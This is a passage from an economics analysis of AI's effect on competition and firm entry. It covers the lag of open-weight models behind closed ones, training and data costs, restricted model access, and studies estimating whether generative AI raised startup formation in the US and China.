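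Three months probably understates how far open models lag in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Raschka's method also leaves out models that laboratories use internally but haven't released.

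Even a lag of eight months matters little to most new businesses. A firm that wants to sort invoices or answer customers can use a model that was the best available eight months ago. But a founder building a product that depends on the latest capabilities, such as a tool that finds security flaws, has only a few suppliers to choose from.

Customers also seem to value qualities that benchmarks don't measure. At the same measured intelligence, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones in 2025, yet their share of usage on OpenRouter rose from 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest brand, privacy and customer support as possible reasons. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, finds that a model priced 10% lower has only 0.5–0.7% more usage, and concludes that closed suppliers keep their pricing power for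 critical work. But that estimate compares models of different quality, so it understates how much buyers would respond if the same model got cheaper. In July 2026 the head of the software company Kong told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that open-weight use had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive".

The discount may be shrinking for the most capable models. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi K3.1 Pro is also so large, at three trillion parameters, that a small firm will almost always rent it from a company with the hardware to run it.

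### The cost of joining the leaders

Developers don't publish what their newest models cost to train. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for one frontier training run. Korinek and Vipra report that Gemini Ultra cost $130 million to train in 2023. If training costs tripled every year from that figure, the extrapolated cost of a run in 2026 would be about $3.5 billion.

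Models go out of date quickly, which adds to the barrier to entry. A newcomer can overtake the leaders with one good release, but it will need another within months, so it has to raise enough money for a series of models.

Data has also become more expensive. Küsters and Kullas report that OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology, and that Anthropic settled a copyright case with authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Anthropic can afford that, but many startups couldn't. Küsters and Kullas still rate data as a smaller worry than computing power, partly because of synthetic data.

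A shortage of computing power can limit even a successful newcomer. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of capacity, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the weights offered a way around the shortage, since other companies could then run the model on their own chips. But Moonshot doesn't automatically earn anything when they do, which makes it harder to pay for the next model.

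Other developers have obtained computing power through ties with cloud companies. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic made Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. Such ties give cloud companies a stake in which developer succeeds, but the ties are not always exclusive. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic's models, and Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, has begun to sell them too.

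### Models that only some customers can buy

Customers can't switch to a model that its developer won't sell to them. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos models to selected companies because the models can find and exploit security flaws. The OECD warns that such arrangements can give the chosen companies an undue advantage and make them reluctant to change supplier.

There is a good safety reason for keeping a model that can break into computer systems away from the public, but doing so still affects competition. Suppose an established security company gets such a model six months before a startup does. The established company can find flaws in its customers' systems that the startup can't, and sign those customers to long contracts before the startup has access. The startup's disadvantage comes from later access rather than a higher price, so none of the price indexes would show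 it.

Restricted access affects few founders now, because most businesses don't need the capabilities that developers withhold. It would affect many more if developers kept their best general models for themselves or their partners. At present, the prospect of losing sales discourages them from doing so.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

A firm's AI bill can rise even when the price of tokens falls. A chatbot might use 2,000 tokens to answer a question about a contract, which costs two cents at $10 per million tokens. Suppose the price then falls by 80%, to $2 per million, and the firm starts using an AI agent to read the whole contract, compare it with earlier ones, draft changes and check its own work. If the agent uses 500,000 tokens, the job costs $1, or 50 times as much. After an 80% price cut, the bill rises if the firm uses more than five times as many tokens, and the OECD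 notes that agents can use many times more tokens than a simple chatbot.

The firm may still be better off, because the agent does work that would have taken a lawyer an hour. The higher bill reflects a larger job rather than a price increase. But a founder who budgets from token prices alone could badly underestimate the cost of an AI-run business.

A cost that grows with use is less of a barrier to entry than a flat fee. But large companies can negotiate volume discounts, which become a bigger advantage as AI makes up more of total costs. Published price lists don't show how large these discounts are.

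### Applications

The application layer is the easiest to enter because a founder can rent a model and switch suppliers later. Demand also varies enough between uses to leave room for specialists. Programmers on OpenRouter choose models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use weaker and cheaper ones.

Reaching customers is harder, because Google and Microsoft can build AI into software that people already use. Küsters and Kullas also worry about assistants that learn a user's habits, since the user can't take that history to another company's product. The OECD lists similar risks, including default placement and exclusive distribution deals. These risks have not yet been shown to cause measurable harm, and they threaten a startup's growth more than its ability to launch.

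### Which layers are contestable

Chips are the hardest layer for new suppliers to enter. Nvidia has held most of the market for years, and only the largest technology companies have challenged it with their own chips. A few companies dominate general cloud computing, which is very expensive to enter, but the business of running open-weight models for others is highly competitive.

The market for AI models is currently open to new suppliers, but less so at the frontier. For ordinary tasks, a founder can choose among dozens of suppliers, so a monopoly price like the one in Athey and Scott Morton's model is implausible. At the frontier, a handful of companies compete hard, and joining them takes billions of dollars or a partnership with a cloud provider. The frontier is an oligopoly, but it is far more competitive than Korinek and Vipra feared when they compared AI with internet platforms.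 On current evidence, the price of AI models isn't a good reason to expect fewer new firms in the rest of the economy.

This openness depends heavily on a small group of companies that give their weights away. Several of the best are Chinese, and any of them could decide to sell access instead. Governments could also restrict open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. If the strongest open models disappeared, the remaining ones would become outdated within a few months, and the leading companies would face much less pressure to keep prices down.

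### Signs that the model layer is closing

A longer lag for open-weight models, especially on private tests, would be the clearest warning that the market is becoming less open to new suppliers. When progress speeds up, the gap in ability can also grow even if the lag in months stays the same. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it was three points behind the best closed model on one widely used index. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models or a revision of the index could explain the change, and two months is too short a period to establish a trend.

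Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead in one technical area by training directly on feedback from their users. If open models fell further behind mainly on tasks where the leaders have the most users, that would be the first good evidence that the data loop that Hagiu and Wright describe works for language models.

If the quality-adjusted price of AI models stopped falling while chips kept getting cheaper to run, that would be another warning sign, because suppliers would probably be keeping the savings. Higher launch prices alone would prove little, since a new model may be worth more.

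Turnover among the leading companies is a better measure of the market's openness than turnover among their models. The same three developers could hold the lead for years while new versions of their models replaced each other every few months. If no newcomer joined them in that time, and they offered their best models to fewer customers or released them later, the market would have closed even though the model rankings still changed every month.

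## Whether large or small firms gain more from using AI

An established insurer and a new broker can rent the same AI model at much the same price, but they may not gain equally from it. The insurer has years of claims records and staff who can adapt the model to them. The broker has no old systems to work around and may be able to use the model instead of hiring someone. Most studies of the AI that companies used in the 2010s found that larger companies gained more. There is less evidence on the general models that firms rent today, and it is more mixed.

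### Listed companies that hired AI specialists

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, followed about 1,000 listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. They measured each company's investment in AI by the share of its employees whose CVs showed AI skills. They counted a skill as AI-related if it often appeared alongside machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing in a set of 180 million job adverts.

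Companies whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation more had about 19.5% more sales growth and 18.1% more employment growth over the eight years. The extra growth came two or three years after the hiring, and these companies had not been growing faster beforehand.

A company might still hire AI staff because it expects to grow. Babina and colleagues therefore looked at where companies had recruited before 2010. Companies that already hired from universities with many AI researchers later found it easier to hire AI graduates, for reasons mostly unrelated to their growth prospects. When the researchers counted only the AI hiring predicted by these earlier ties, they estimated a 32% effect on sales. The estimate is imprecise, but it supports the view that AI caused some of the growth.

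The growth came from new products rather than lower costs. Companies with more AI workers registered more trademarks and product patents, but their costs rose about as fast as their sales, and sales per worker did not change.

In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) study the use of AI to set prices. They count a listed company as an adopter if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned pricing. Such jobs peaked in 2021 at 1.5% of all pricing jobs. A company with twice the sales of another in 2010 was about seven percentage points more likely to have adopted by early 2024.

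Both studies divide companies into thirds by their number of employees in 2010. The table shows the extra growth associated with one standard deviation more AI workers, or with a one-percentage-point higher share of AI jobs among a company's pricing jobs.

| Listed companies | Sales, AI workers | Employment, AI workers | Sales, AI pricing | Employment, AI pricing | Markup, AI pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
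| Smallest third | −0.1% | −2.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | −0.2% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 3.2% | 3.0% | −0.2% |

None of the figures for the smallest third of companies differs reliably from zero. But in the study by Babina and colleagues, the middle third gained almost as much as the largest, and dropping the biggest 5% of companies hardly changes the overall result. Their evidence suggests that companies had to reach a certain size to gain from employing AI specialists, but didn't have to be among the very largest. Even the small companies in these studies are publicly traded, so the results provide little evidence about a startup with six employees.

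Surprisingly, the markup column shows that AI pricing went with higher markups only in the middle third. Better pricing can raise sales without raising markups. Suppose a hotel room costs $40 to service, and a business traveller would pay $100 for it and a student $60. If the hotel must set one price, it earns the most by charging $100, a markup of 2.5, and the student doesn't book. If an algorithm can tell the two customers apart, the hotel can charge each what they would pay. Sales then rise from $100 to $160, and the average markup falls to 2. It is unclear whether this happened at the largest companies, but the study gives little support to the claim that AI pricing helps them in particular to widen their margins.

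Industries that hired more AI workers also became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues find that a one standard deviation increase in this hiring was associated with a rise of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the top company's share of sales among listed companies. Firooz and colleagues' regressions for the same years show a much larger increase of six to eight points. Census data that include private firms also show the four largest firms gaining share. These industries may have differed in other ways, so the link between AI and concentration is less certain than the link between AI and company growth.

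### What a firm's own records add

Much of the AI in these studies made predictions from a company's own data. Suppose a lender is estimating how often a certain kind of borrower defaults, and the true rate is 10%. An estimate based on 100 past loans to such borrowers will typically be off by about three percentage points, while one based on 10,000 loans will be off by about 0.3. The larger lender can offer good borrowers a lower interest rate and avoid bad ones, and a new lender can't get that advantage by hiring a better programmer.

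The developer of a general model has already done most of the training, so a new lender can use one on its first day to read pay slips, answer customers or write software, with no loan records of its own. It still can't use the model to predict which of its borrowers will default. Large firms' data should therefore matter less for work with language and code than for forecasting.

Mihet and colleagues test their distinction between raw and processed data over 2000–2023, using the launch of Amazon's cloud service in 2006 and the arrival of the transformer in 2017. Cheaper computing favoured data-rich firms. But *Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also reports that access to processed data narrowed the performance gap between AI leaders and laggards.

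A rented language model is arguably processed data of this kind, because its developer has turned large amounts of text into something a firm can use directly. But the firms that lag in AI may be large, old-fashioned companies, so a narrower gap does not necessarily favour small firms. Most of the period also predates ChatGPT and the models that firms now rent.

### Cheaper computing in China

The strongest evidence that AI can change an industry without changing firm entry comes from China. In 2013, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM entered China's cloud market, and the price of computing dropped sharply. In *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration*, Lu, Phillips and Yang (2025) compare subsequent changes in industries that relied heavily on cloud computing or AI with those in other industries. They use the Chinese business register, which records the opening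 and closing of even the smallest firms.

| After the price fall | Industries that used more cloud computing | Industries that used more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm entry | Rose | No change |
| Closures of small firms | Rose most | Rose |
| Closures of large firms | Rose | Fell |
| Chance of being acquired | Rose | Fell |
| Concentration | Fell | Rose |

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to fixed costs. Cloud computing lowers these costs, but AI also required data and specialists, and a large firm could spread the cost of those over more sales. They therefore expected AI to reduce firm entry, but they found no effect.

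These results seem to conflict with those of Mihet and colleagues, in which cheaper computing favoured data-rich firms. Both can be right if the effect depends on how firms use the computing. For example, a small shop that rents finished software no longer needs its own server, while a large retailer can train more models on its sales records.

The Chinese study has two weaknesses. It uses a single price drop to study two technologies, and many industries use both. It also identifies AI using keywords from a 2009 textbook, so its results are better evidence about the prediction systems of the 2010s than about chatbots or agents.

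### Using AI, buying it and inventing it

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* distinguishes firms that use AI from those that develop it, and generative AI from earlier kinds. It finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. This is compatible with the growth of large companies in the United States, because a company can win customers without raising its markup. Babina and colleagues found no change in the markups of companies that invested in AI.

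Among firms that develop AI rather than just use it, the OECD finds that AI patenting is associated with faster markup growth, particularly in information and communication technology, where companies sell AI. Sales are also more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. These are correlations, and may arise because profitable companies can afford to patent more. But they suggest that market power is a greater concern among AI's suppliers than among the firms that use it.

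The OECD sees openings for smaller firms and advantages for capable ones in generative AI, but it bases both claims only on descriptive evidence about exposure, meaning how much of a firm's work AI could affect. Exposure shows where gains are possible, not which firms have made them. A ten-person law firm and a thousand-person one may be equally exposed even if only one of them uses AI. Capable firms are also not necessarily large, since a five-person software company may be better prepared for AI than a distributor with 500 employees.

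How a firm gets its AI may matter as much as the kind of AI. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, date adoption from when a firm installed an AI product, rather than from its hiring. Adopters later patented more than other firms. The gains were not concentrated among larger firms, and they were stronger at firms with a narrow range of business.

This contrast fits the argument in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina 2026) that studies reach different conclusions partly because some measure AI that firms build and others measure AI that firms buy. Building AI requires a team of specialists, which is a large fixed cost, whereas installing a product is usually a smaller one. However, a small firm can patent more inventions and still lose customers to a large competitor.

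### How adoption differs by size

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, find this across 15 OECD countries, and the mix of industries does not explain it. Firms with educated staff, good computer skills and other digital systems are also more likely to adopt it. For comparisons of this kind, the OECD (2026) writes one program that experts in each country run on confidential survey records, which makes the results easier to compare than separately published national figures.

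The US Census Bureau asks employers of every size whether they use AI in any business function, and finds the highest use among those with at least 20 employees. The European Union's survey covers a list of technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, so a typical startup is too small to be included.

Surveys that ask whether anyone at a firm uses AI can make the gap between large and small firms look wider than it is. Suppose every worker has a 2% chance of using AI, whatever the size of the employer. A firm with five workers then has about a 10% chance of having at least one user, while a firm with 250 workers has a 99% chance. The survey would show much higher adoption among large firms, even though workers at both are equally likely to use AI. Comparing the share of workers who use AI, or the share of tasks that involve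 it, would be fairer.

For founders, a firm's age may matter more than its size. Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was especially common among younger and more productive firms. That is encouraging for new businesses, though the survey could include only young firms that had survived long enough to take part.

### Why gains for small firms may not bring new ones

AI can help existing small firms and still reduce the number of them that a market can support. Suppose 3,000 people in a city pay for help with their taxes, and a three-person accounting firm can serve 100 of them, so the city has work for 30 such firms. If AI lets each firm serve 150 clients, 20 firms are enough. All 30 can stay busy only if lower prices or better service bring in another 1,500 clients. Until then, a founder would be entering a market that already has too many firms, even though all of them are small and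 use AI well.

AI may also keep open small firms that would otherwise have closed. Customers may be no worse off, but there would be fewer openings for new firms.

Gains at existing firms can also raise the salaries that founders give up when they leave. Lu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Salgado, which found that technology favouring skilled workers explains a significant part of the fall in American business formation over three decades. Such technology raises what skilled people can earn as employees. In the earlier example of free entry, a founder gave up a salary of $60,000. If AI raises that salary to $80,000, founding a firm becomes more attractive than before only if AI also cuts her other start-up costs by more than $20,000.

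Gains for large firms also do not necessarily reduce entry, as the Chinese results show. Even the smallest firms in most of these studies already have customers, records and experienced staff, which a founder starts without.

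## Whether generative AI is causing more firms to start

Americans applied to start businesses in record numbers in the first half of 2026, but interest rates, remote work and the recovery from the pandemic have also affected founders since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have therefore asked whether firm entry grew faster in industries or places where AI is more useful, and most studies so far find that it did. Their estimates of the difference range from about 4% to more than 20%, but none of the studies shows convincingly that AI caused all of it.

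The studies use versions of a method called difference-in-differences. For example, web design and roofing might each have had 1,000 new firms in the year before ChatGPT, then 1,300 and 1,100 respectively in a later year. The number of new firms rose by 30% in web design and 10% in roofing, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference, 20 percentage points. This assumes that without AI, it would have grown at the same rate in both industries. Researchers check whether the two grew at similar rates before ChatGPT's release, but that can't rule out some other change that began to favour web design around the same time.

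### Scoring an industry's exposure to AI

Bena and colleagues score industries by what people actually use AI for. Anthropic publishes an index, drawn from millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude, of how much of that use goes to each of about 19,000 work tasks. In December 2024 one task, modifying existing software, took up nearly 7% of it. Bena and colleagues combine the tasks into a score for each occupation, and then average over an industry's workers:

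industry exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the industry's workers × occupation's score)

Programmers score 0.59 and roofers 0.0001, so an industry with one programmer for every nine roofers would score about 0.06. Software publishing scores 0.12 and coal mining 0.0008.

The main comparison splits industries at the median exposure score, which is only about 0.004, roughly the score of car dealers. Much of the "highly exposed" half therefore consists of industries whose workers do few of the things people use Claude for. If AI were responsible, most of the effect would probably come from a few industries such as software, so a large average effect across the whole half is rather surprising.

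Gallacher uses an older index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, which scores occupations by what AI could help with instead of by actual use. The two approaches rank industries similarly, with a correlation of 0.7. Bena and colleagues get similar results when they replace the Claude data with Microsoft Copilot data.

Both indexes describe the staff of existing firms, though, not the work of a founder. The Claude index gives taxi and limousine services a slightly higher score than telecoms carriers, probably because ride-hailing companies employ many programmers, but someone starting a taxi firm with one car employs none. AI may help a restaurant founder a lot with permits, menus and advertising, even though cooks and waiters score close to zero.

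Marchesi and Tang, two finance researchers at the University of Chicago, began with the usual kind of score. Their paper *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* measures how far AI can assist with each industry's tasks. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a Chicago dissertation with the same title as their later working paper, scores how far AI can help with the early work of starting a firm, which is more relevant to firm entry. It uses language models to identify that work from handbooks, business guides and case studies, and checks the scores against a survey of 582 new American entrepreneurs.

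### How much faster entry grew in exposed American industries

The best-known estimate, the 20% from Bena and colleagues, is based on Data Axle, a commercial database of American businesses. They count new single-location firms in 286 narrow industries from 2020 to 2024. The data are compatible with anything from about 4% to 47%.

The increase is only 3.8% in the Census Bureau's business applications, which cover the whole country, and about 6% in the bureau's projections of new employer firms. Part of the gap between these figures and the 20% Data Axle estimate arises because the Census series covers about 20 broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed and unexposed industries, and this would hide some of a real effect. But the Data Axle estimate gives every industry equal weight, and the median industry had only seven recorded new firms a year, so two more would be an increase of nearly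 30%. The Data Axle sample averages about 18,000 new firms a year, while the country gains more than 400,000 new employers. The 20% describes a typical industry in the database, and the Census figures are probably a better guide to the typical new firm.

Gallacher compares business applications in October 2022 and March 2026 across 19 sectors. Each additional point of AI exposure, roughly the gap between real estate and education, is associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications. Applications grew by 46% in professional services, which are highly exposed, and by 7% in construction. Finance has the highest exposure score, but its applications also grew by only 7%. Growth was fastest in the management of companies, where applications nearly doubled, but from just 3,200 a month. Without that sector, the association falls to about 10 percentage points per point of exposure,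 which is still clearly positive.

Exposed sectors pulled ahead slightly in early 2023, lost that lead over the following year, and pulled ahead again from spring 2024, with the gap growing through March 2026. Gallacher suggests that founders experimented with ChatGPT at first, and that the later rise followed the arrival of AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks. This explanation is plausible, but Bena and colleagues, using some of the same Census data, find an effect from the first quarter of 2023. When Gallacher averages over all the months since ChatGPT's release, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

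| Study | Measure of entry | Extra growth where exposure is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues | New firms in Data Axle, 2020–2024 | 20%, more exposed half of industries |
| Bena and colleagues | Census applications, January 2020 to April 2025 | 3.8%, more exposed half of sectors |
| Bena and colleagues | Projected employer firms, same period | 5.6–6.2%, more exposed half of sectors |
| Gallacher | Census applications, October 2022 to March 2026 | 15 percentage points per point of exposure |
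| *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* | New firms after ChatGPT's release | Over 10%, industries where AI helps founders more |
| Carreño, as reported by Asia Business Daily | Business formation to 2025 | About 9 percentage points above the pre-pandemic trend |

The Chicago dissertation has the best evidence on why entry rose. The increase is concentrated in industries where AI can help and where founders need to experiment before they know whether a product will sell. The dissertation finds no sign that capital moved towards these industries or that AI made up for founders' missing skills. This fits the argument that AI, like cloud computing before it, makes it cheaper to test a business.

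Applications with planned wages, which come from founders who plan to hire, however, fell nationally between October 2022 and March 2026, though by less in sectors more exposed to AI. Gallacher estimates that a sector with an exposure score of zero lost about 28% of them, and that the loss was about 11 percentage points smaller for each extra point of exposure. Even a sector as exposed as finance would be expected to lose about 5%.

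### Smaller firms in more places

In the Data Axle sample, entry rose among firms smaller than their industry's usual starting size and did not change reliably among larger ones. Bena and colleagues also matched about 42,500 startups in Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies, to their employees' LinkedIn profiles. Startups in the more exposed categories had about 25% fewer employees at the end of their first calendar year than they would have had without the change after 2022. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, likewise find that solo founders account for a disproportionate share of the growth in launches on Product Hunt, a website for new products.

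Bena and colleagues nevertheless find 7% more employment in very young firms in exposed industries, and conclude that the increase in the number of new firms more than offset their smaller size. But their other two estimates, 20% more firms with 25% fewer staff each, imply a 10% fall in employment (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). Each of the three estimates comes from a different source, and the 7% comes from official payroll data covering far more than Crunchbase startups. The most likely explanation is that ordinary new firms shrank by much less than 25%. Gusto reports that firms founded in 2024 in AI-enabled industries had about 6% fewer staff after a year than those founded in 2023, though the 2023 founders already had ChatGPT. The 7% estimate is also imprecise enough that the data do not quite rule out zero.

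Entry spread geographically as well. Outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three main centres of venture capital, entry in exposed industries rose by about 25% relative to other industries, while inside them it did not change. Entry fell in counties that already specialised in the industry concerned. Bena and colleagues infer that founders who use AI need local investors and specialists less. However, founders leaving San Francisco during the pandemic to work from cheaper places would produce much the same pattern.

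The startups' products strengthen the case that AI is involved. Of the Crunchbase startups founded in 2023 or later with enough information to classify, 43% sell something built on AI. The share rose most in the categories with the highest exposure. Without generative AI, some of these founders would surely have started a different company, but their current products would not have been possible.

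### Small firms in China

Cai and colleagues compare places instead of industries. They divide China into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometres each and locate more than 12 million firms that registered between 2021 and 2024. They take an AI patent from 2010–2019 as a sign that people in a hexagon know how to use AI. About 6% of the hexagons had at least one such patent, and the study compares these with other hexagons in the same city and the same quarter.

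After ChatGPT's release, each hexagon with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than those without. Across 10,183 hexagons and eight quarters, that is about 410,000 firms, or 6.0% of all firms registered in the period. The number of new small firms, those with registered capital below 1 million yuan, rose by nearly eight per hexagon, while the number of new larger firms fell by about three. The 6.0% estimate depends heavily on a few hexagons with very many new firms. In one version of the analysis that limits the influence of extreme values, the increase is half as large, which would lower the national figure to about 3%.

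A more serious problem is that the method compares numbers of firms, not percentage growth. If entry by small firms doubles everywhere, a business district with 50 new small firms a quarter gains 50 more and a village with one gains one more, and the method attributes the other 49 to AI. Entry by small firms did nearly double nationwide after late 2022, while entry by larger firms roughly halved, so we would expect any busy district to show more new small firms and fewer new large ones, with or without AI patents. The absence of a gap before ChatGPT does little to rule this out, because national entry was fairly steady then.

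The national change had other causes. China began to dismantle its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. Retail had the largest increase in new firms, and catering and entertainment also had increases, while software had no reliable increase. Business services had the second-largest increase, which fits the AI explanation better. A new company law also took effect in July 2024 and required founders to pay in their registered capital within five years. This gave them a reason to register less capital, which would make new firms look smaller in these data.

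Cai and colleagues tested whether innovative districts in general had the same surge. Districts with unusually many patents in fields other than AI did not, which is evidence for their interpretation. Hui Chen of MIT, who discussed their paper at a webinar in January 2026, replied that the test should single out as small a share of districts as the AI measure does. Only 6% of districts have an AI patent, whereas the test compares the top quarter for other patents with the rest. AI patents may therefore just mark the country's main innovation hubs.

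Chen also asked whether AI was replacing ambitious startups with marginal ones. He roughly estimated that the capital new firms register fell by about 1.2 trillion yuan a year. Registered capital is money promised rather than spent, so real investment probably fell by much less. Even so, the number of new firms can rise while the total amount of new business falls.

### Remote work and the pandemic

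Jobs done at a computer are easy to do from home and easy to do with AI. Across Gallacher's 19 sectors, AI exposure and the share of jobs that people can do remotely have a correlation of 0.91, which is far too high to tell the two apart.

Separating the effects of AI and remote work is easier with 82 narrower industries, and the result favours remote work. Without accounting for remote work, each additional point of AI exposure is associated with nearly 16 percentage points more growth in applications. When Gallacher adds remote work to the comparison, the AI estimate falls to about minus 7 and is indistinguishable from zero, while the remote-work estimate stays large. Gallacher argues that remote work isn't a separate cause, because the ability to work remotely is almost a by-product of the features that expose a job to AI. That is a fair objection to controlling for remote work mechanically,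 but it doesn't show that AI was the cause, since the same features would also have attracted founders if remote work alone had become normal.

The timing makes AI a more plausible cause. Remote work spread in 2020, when exposed industries had a burst of applications, but it doesn't obviously explain why they began to pull ahead again in 2024. Some people may have left to work for themselves when companies ordered staff back to the office, but nobody has tested that explanation against these data.

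The pandemic creates a different problem for studies that start in 2020, because it makes their "before" period unusual. Industries that lost many firms in 2020 may simply have recovered later. Bena and colleagues allow industries with high and low closure rates in 2020–2021 to follow separate trends, and their estimates do not change. Their estimated effects are larger when they leave out 2020. These checks deal fairly well with a rebound from closures, but not with a lasting shift to remote work.

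Carreño's comparison with the pre-pandemic trend is more vulnerable because it can count anything that happened during the pandemic as an effect of AI. According to Asia Business Daily, the gap in price growth between more and less exposed industries opened before ChatGPT, persisted after supply disruptions eased, and widened in 2025. AI therefore can't have caused the gap to open, though it may have caused the later widening.

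### Founders who lost their jobs

AI could also increase entry by putting people out of work. A programmer who can't find another job may register a consultancy and be counted as an entrepreneur. According to Bena and colleagues' summary of Bao, Lou and Sun (2025), AI may have pushed displaced workers in the technology sector into starting firms. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes layoffs that could produce such founders. Startups more exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles, and the people who lost their jobs were unemployed for longer and then took lower-paid work.

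Bena and colleagues think opportunity matters more. In exposed industries, the share of founders who came from the fastest-growing employers rose by 4 percentage points after 2022. The share from the fastest-shrinking employers did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Founders in exposed industries did not see their previous pay fall relative to that of other founders, and they were no more likely to take a pay cut.

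The evidence from employers is weaker than it sounds. The estimated rise in founders from shrinking companies is 2.7 points, but this estimate and the one it is compared with each have a standard error of about 2, so the data can't clearly distinguish between them. The sample also includes only founders with both a Crunchbase entry and a LinkedIn profile, so it probably misses people such as a laid-off copywriter who turns freelance. Graduates who never found a first job have no previous employer to measure. The pay data are more persuasive, but only for the kind of startup that Crunchbase covers. Marchesi and Tang find that workers in occupations compatible with AI became more likely to move into self-employment after ChatGPT, which either explanation would predict.

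AI would cause entry in both cases. Founders with a good opportunity have a reason to keep going, but many of those who were short of work would presumably close their firms if someone offered them a job.

### From a gap between industries to a national total

Even a perfect estimate of the gap between exposed and other industries would not show how many firms AI has added. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each group of industries would have had 1,000 new firms without AI, and the gap is 20% in every row.

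| What AI does | New firms, exposed industries | New firms, other industries | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps founders only in exposed industries | 1,200 | 1,000 | +10% |
| Draws founders from other industries into exposed ones | 1,091 | 909 | None |
| Helps all founders, and those in exposed industries more | 1,320 | 1,100 | +21% |

The studies cannot distinguish between these cases. The second is possible because someone who opens an AI design studio might otherwise have opened a shop. The restaurant founder who gets help with permits suggests that the third is also possible, which would mean the estimates are too low.

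If the first case is right and half of all new firms are in exposed industries, the Census-based estimate of about 6% would add about 3% to national entry, raising an entry rate of 9% to just under 9.3%. The 20% estimate would raise it to 9.9%, still far below the 13% of 1980. On these figures, AI has so far closed only about 7–23% of the gap between 9% and 13%. However, most of the data end before 2026, and in Gallacher's estimates the effect was still growing.

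### Evidence that would settle the matter

Counts of employers would add most to the evidence. The Census Bureau's firm counts for the year to March 2024 will be the first to cover a full year after ChatGPT's release. The counts for the following two years will matter more, because Gallacher finds a lasting effect only from spring 2024. If exposed industries gained applications but not employers, AI has mostly helped people to work for themselves. Researchers with access to the confidential records behind these counts could check how often an application now leads to a business that hires employees.

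To separate the effects of AI and remote work on firm entry, economists need to look at industries where work is easy to do from home but hard to hand to AI, perhaps because it depends on personal trust or confidential records. If remote work caused the increase in entry, entry should have grown in those industries too. Tax records that follow people from job to job could show how many founders had just been laid off, including freelancers missing from Crunchbase.

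An experiment would be more convincing than any of these. A small-business agency could offer AI tools and training to a random half of the people who ask it for advice, then count how many in each half have opened a firm, and hired someone, two years later. Because the halves would be chosen at random, differences in remote work or in how the pandemic affected each industry would not bias the comparison. But nearly everyone can already use a chatbot, so the experiment would measure the effect of better tools and training, not of AI itself. It would also miss any effect on competitors.

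## Whether the new firms grow and stay independent

Fast-growing firms account for almost half of gross job creation in the United States. Even if AI brings many more new firms, dynamism will therefore recover little unless some of them grow quickly and take customers from older companies.

Suppose 1,000 firms open with five employees each, and half close within five years. Of the 500 survivors, 480 still have five employees and 20 have grown to 200, so together they employ 6,400 people. If AI adds another 500 firms, half of which survive without growing, employment rises by 1,250. If AI instead helps ten more of the original survivors reach 200 employees, employment rises by 1,950. A growing startup puts less pressure on older companies if one of them buys it.

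### More solo launches, but teams still lead

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studies 160,143 launches on the website Product Hunt. Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023 and kept rising. From 2022 to 2025, solo launches grew nearly 90% more than team launches. The shift toward solo launches was largest in categories where teams had been most common, such as business software and financial technology.

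The share of solo launches that received an update on the site within a year fell from 4.9% before ChatGPT to 3% afterwards. But if the number of solo launches doubled, the number with an update would rise by about a fifth. Making launches easier can therefore increase the number of serious projects even if a smaller share of launches are serious.

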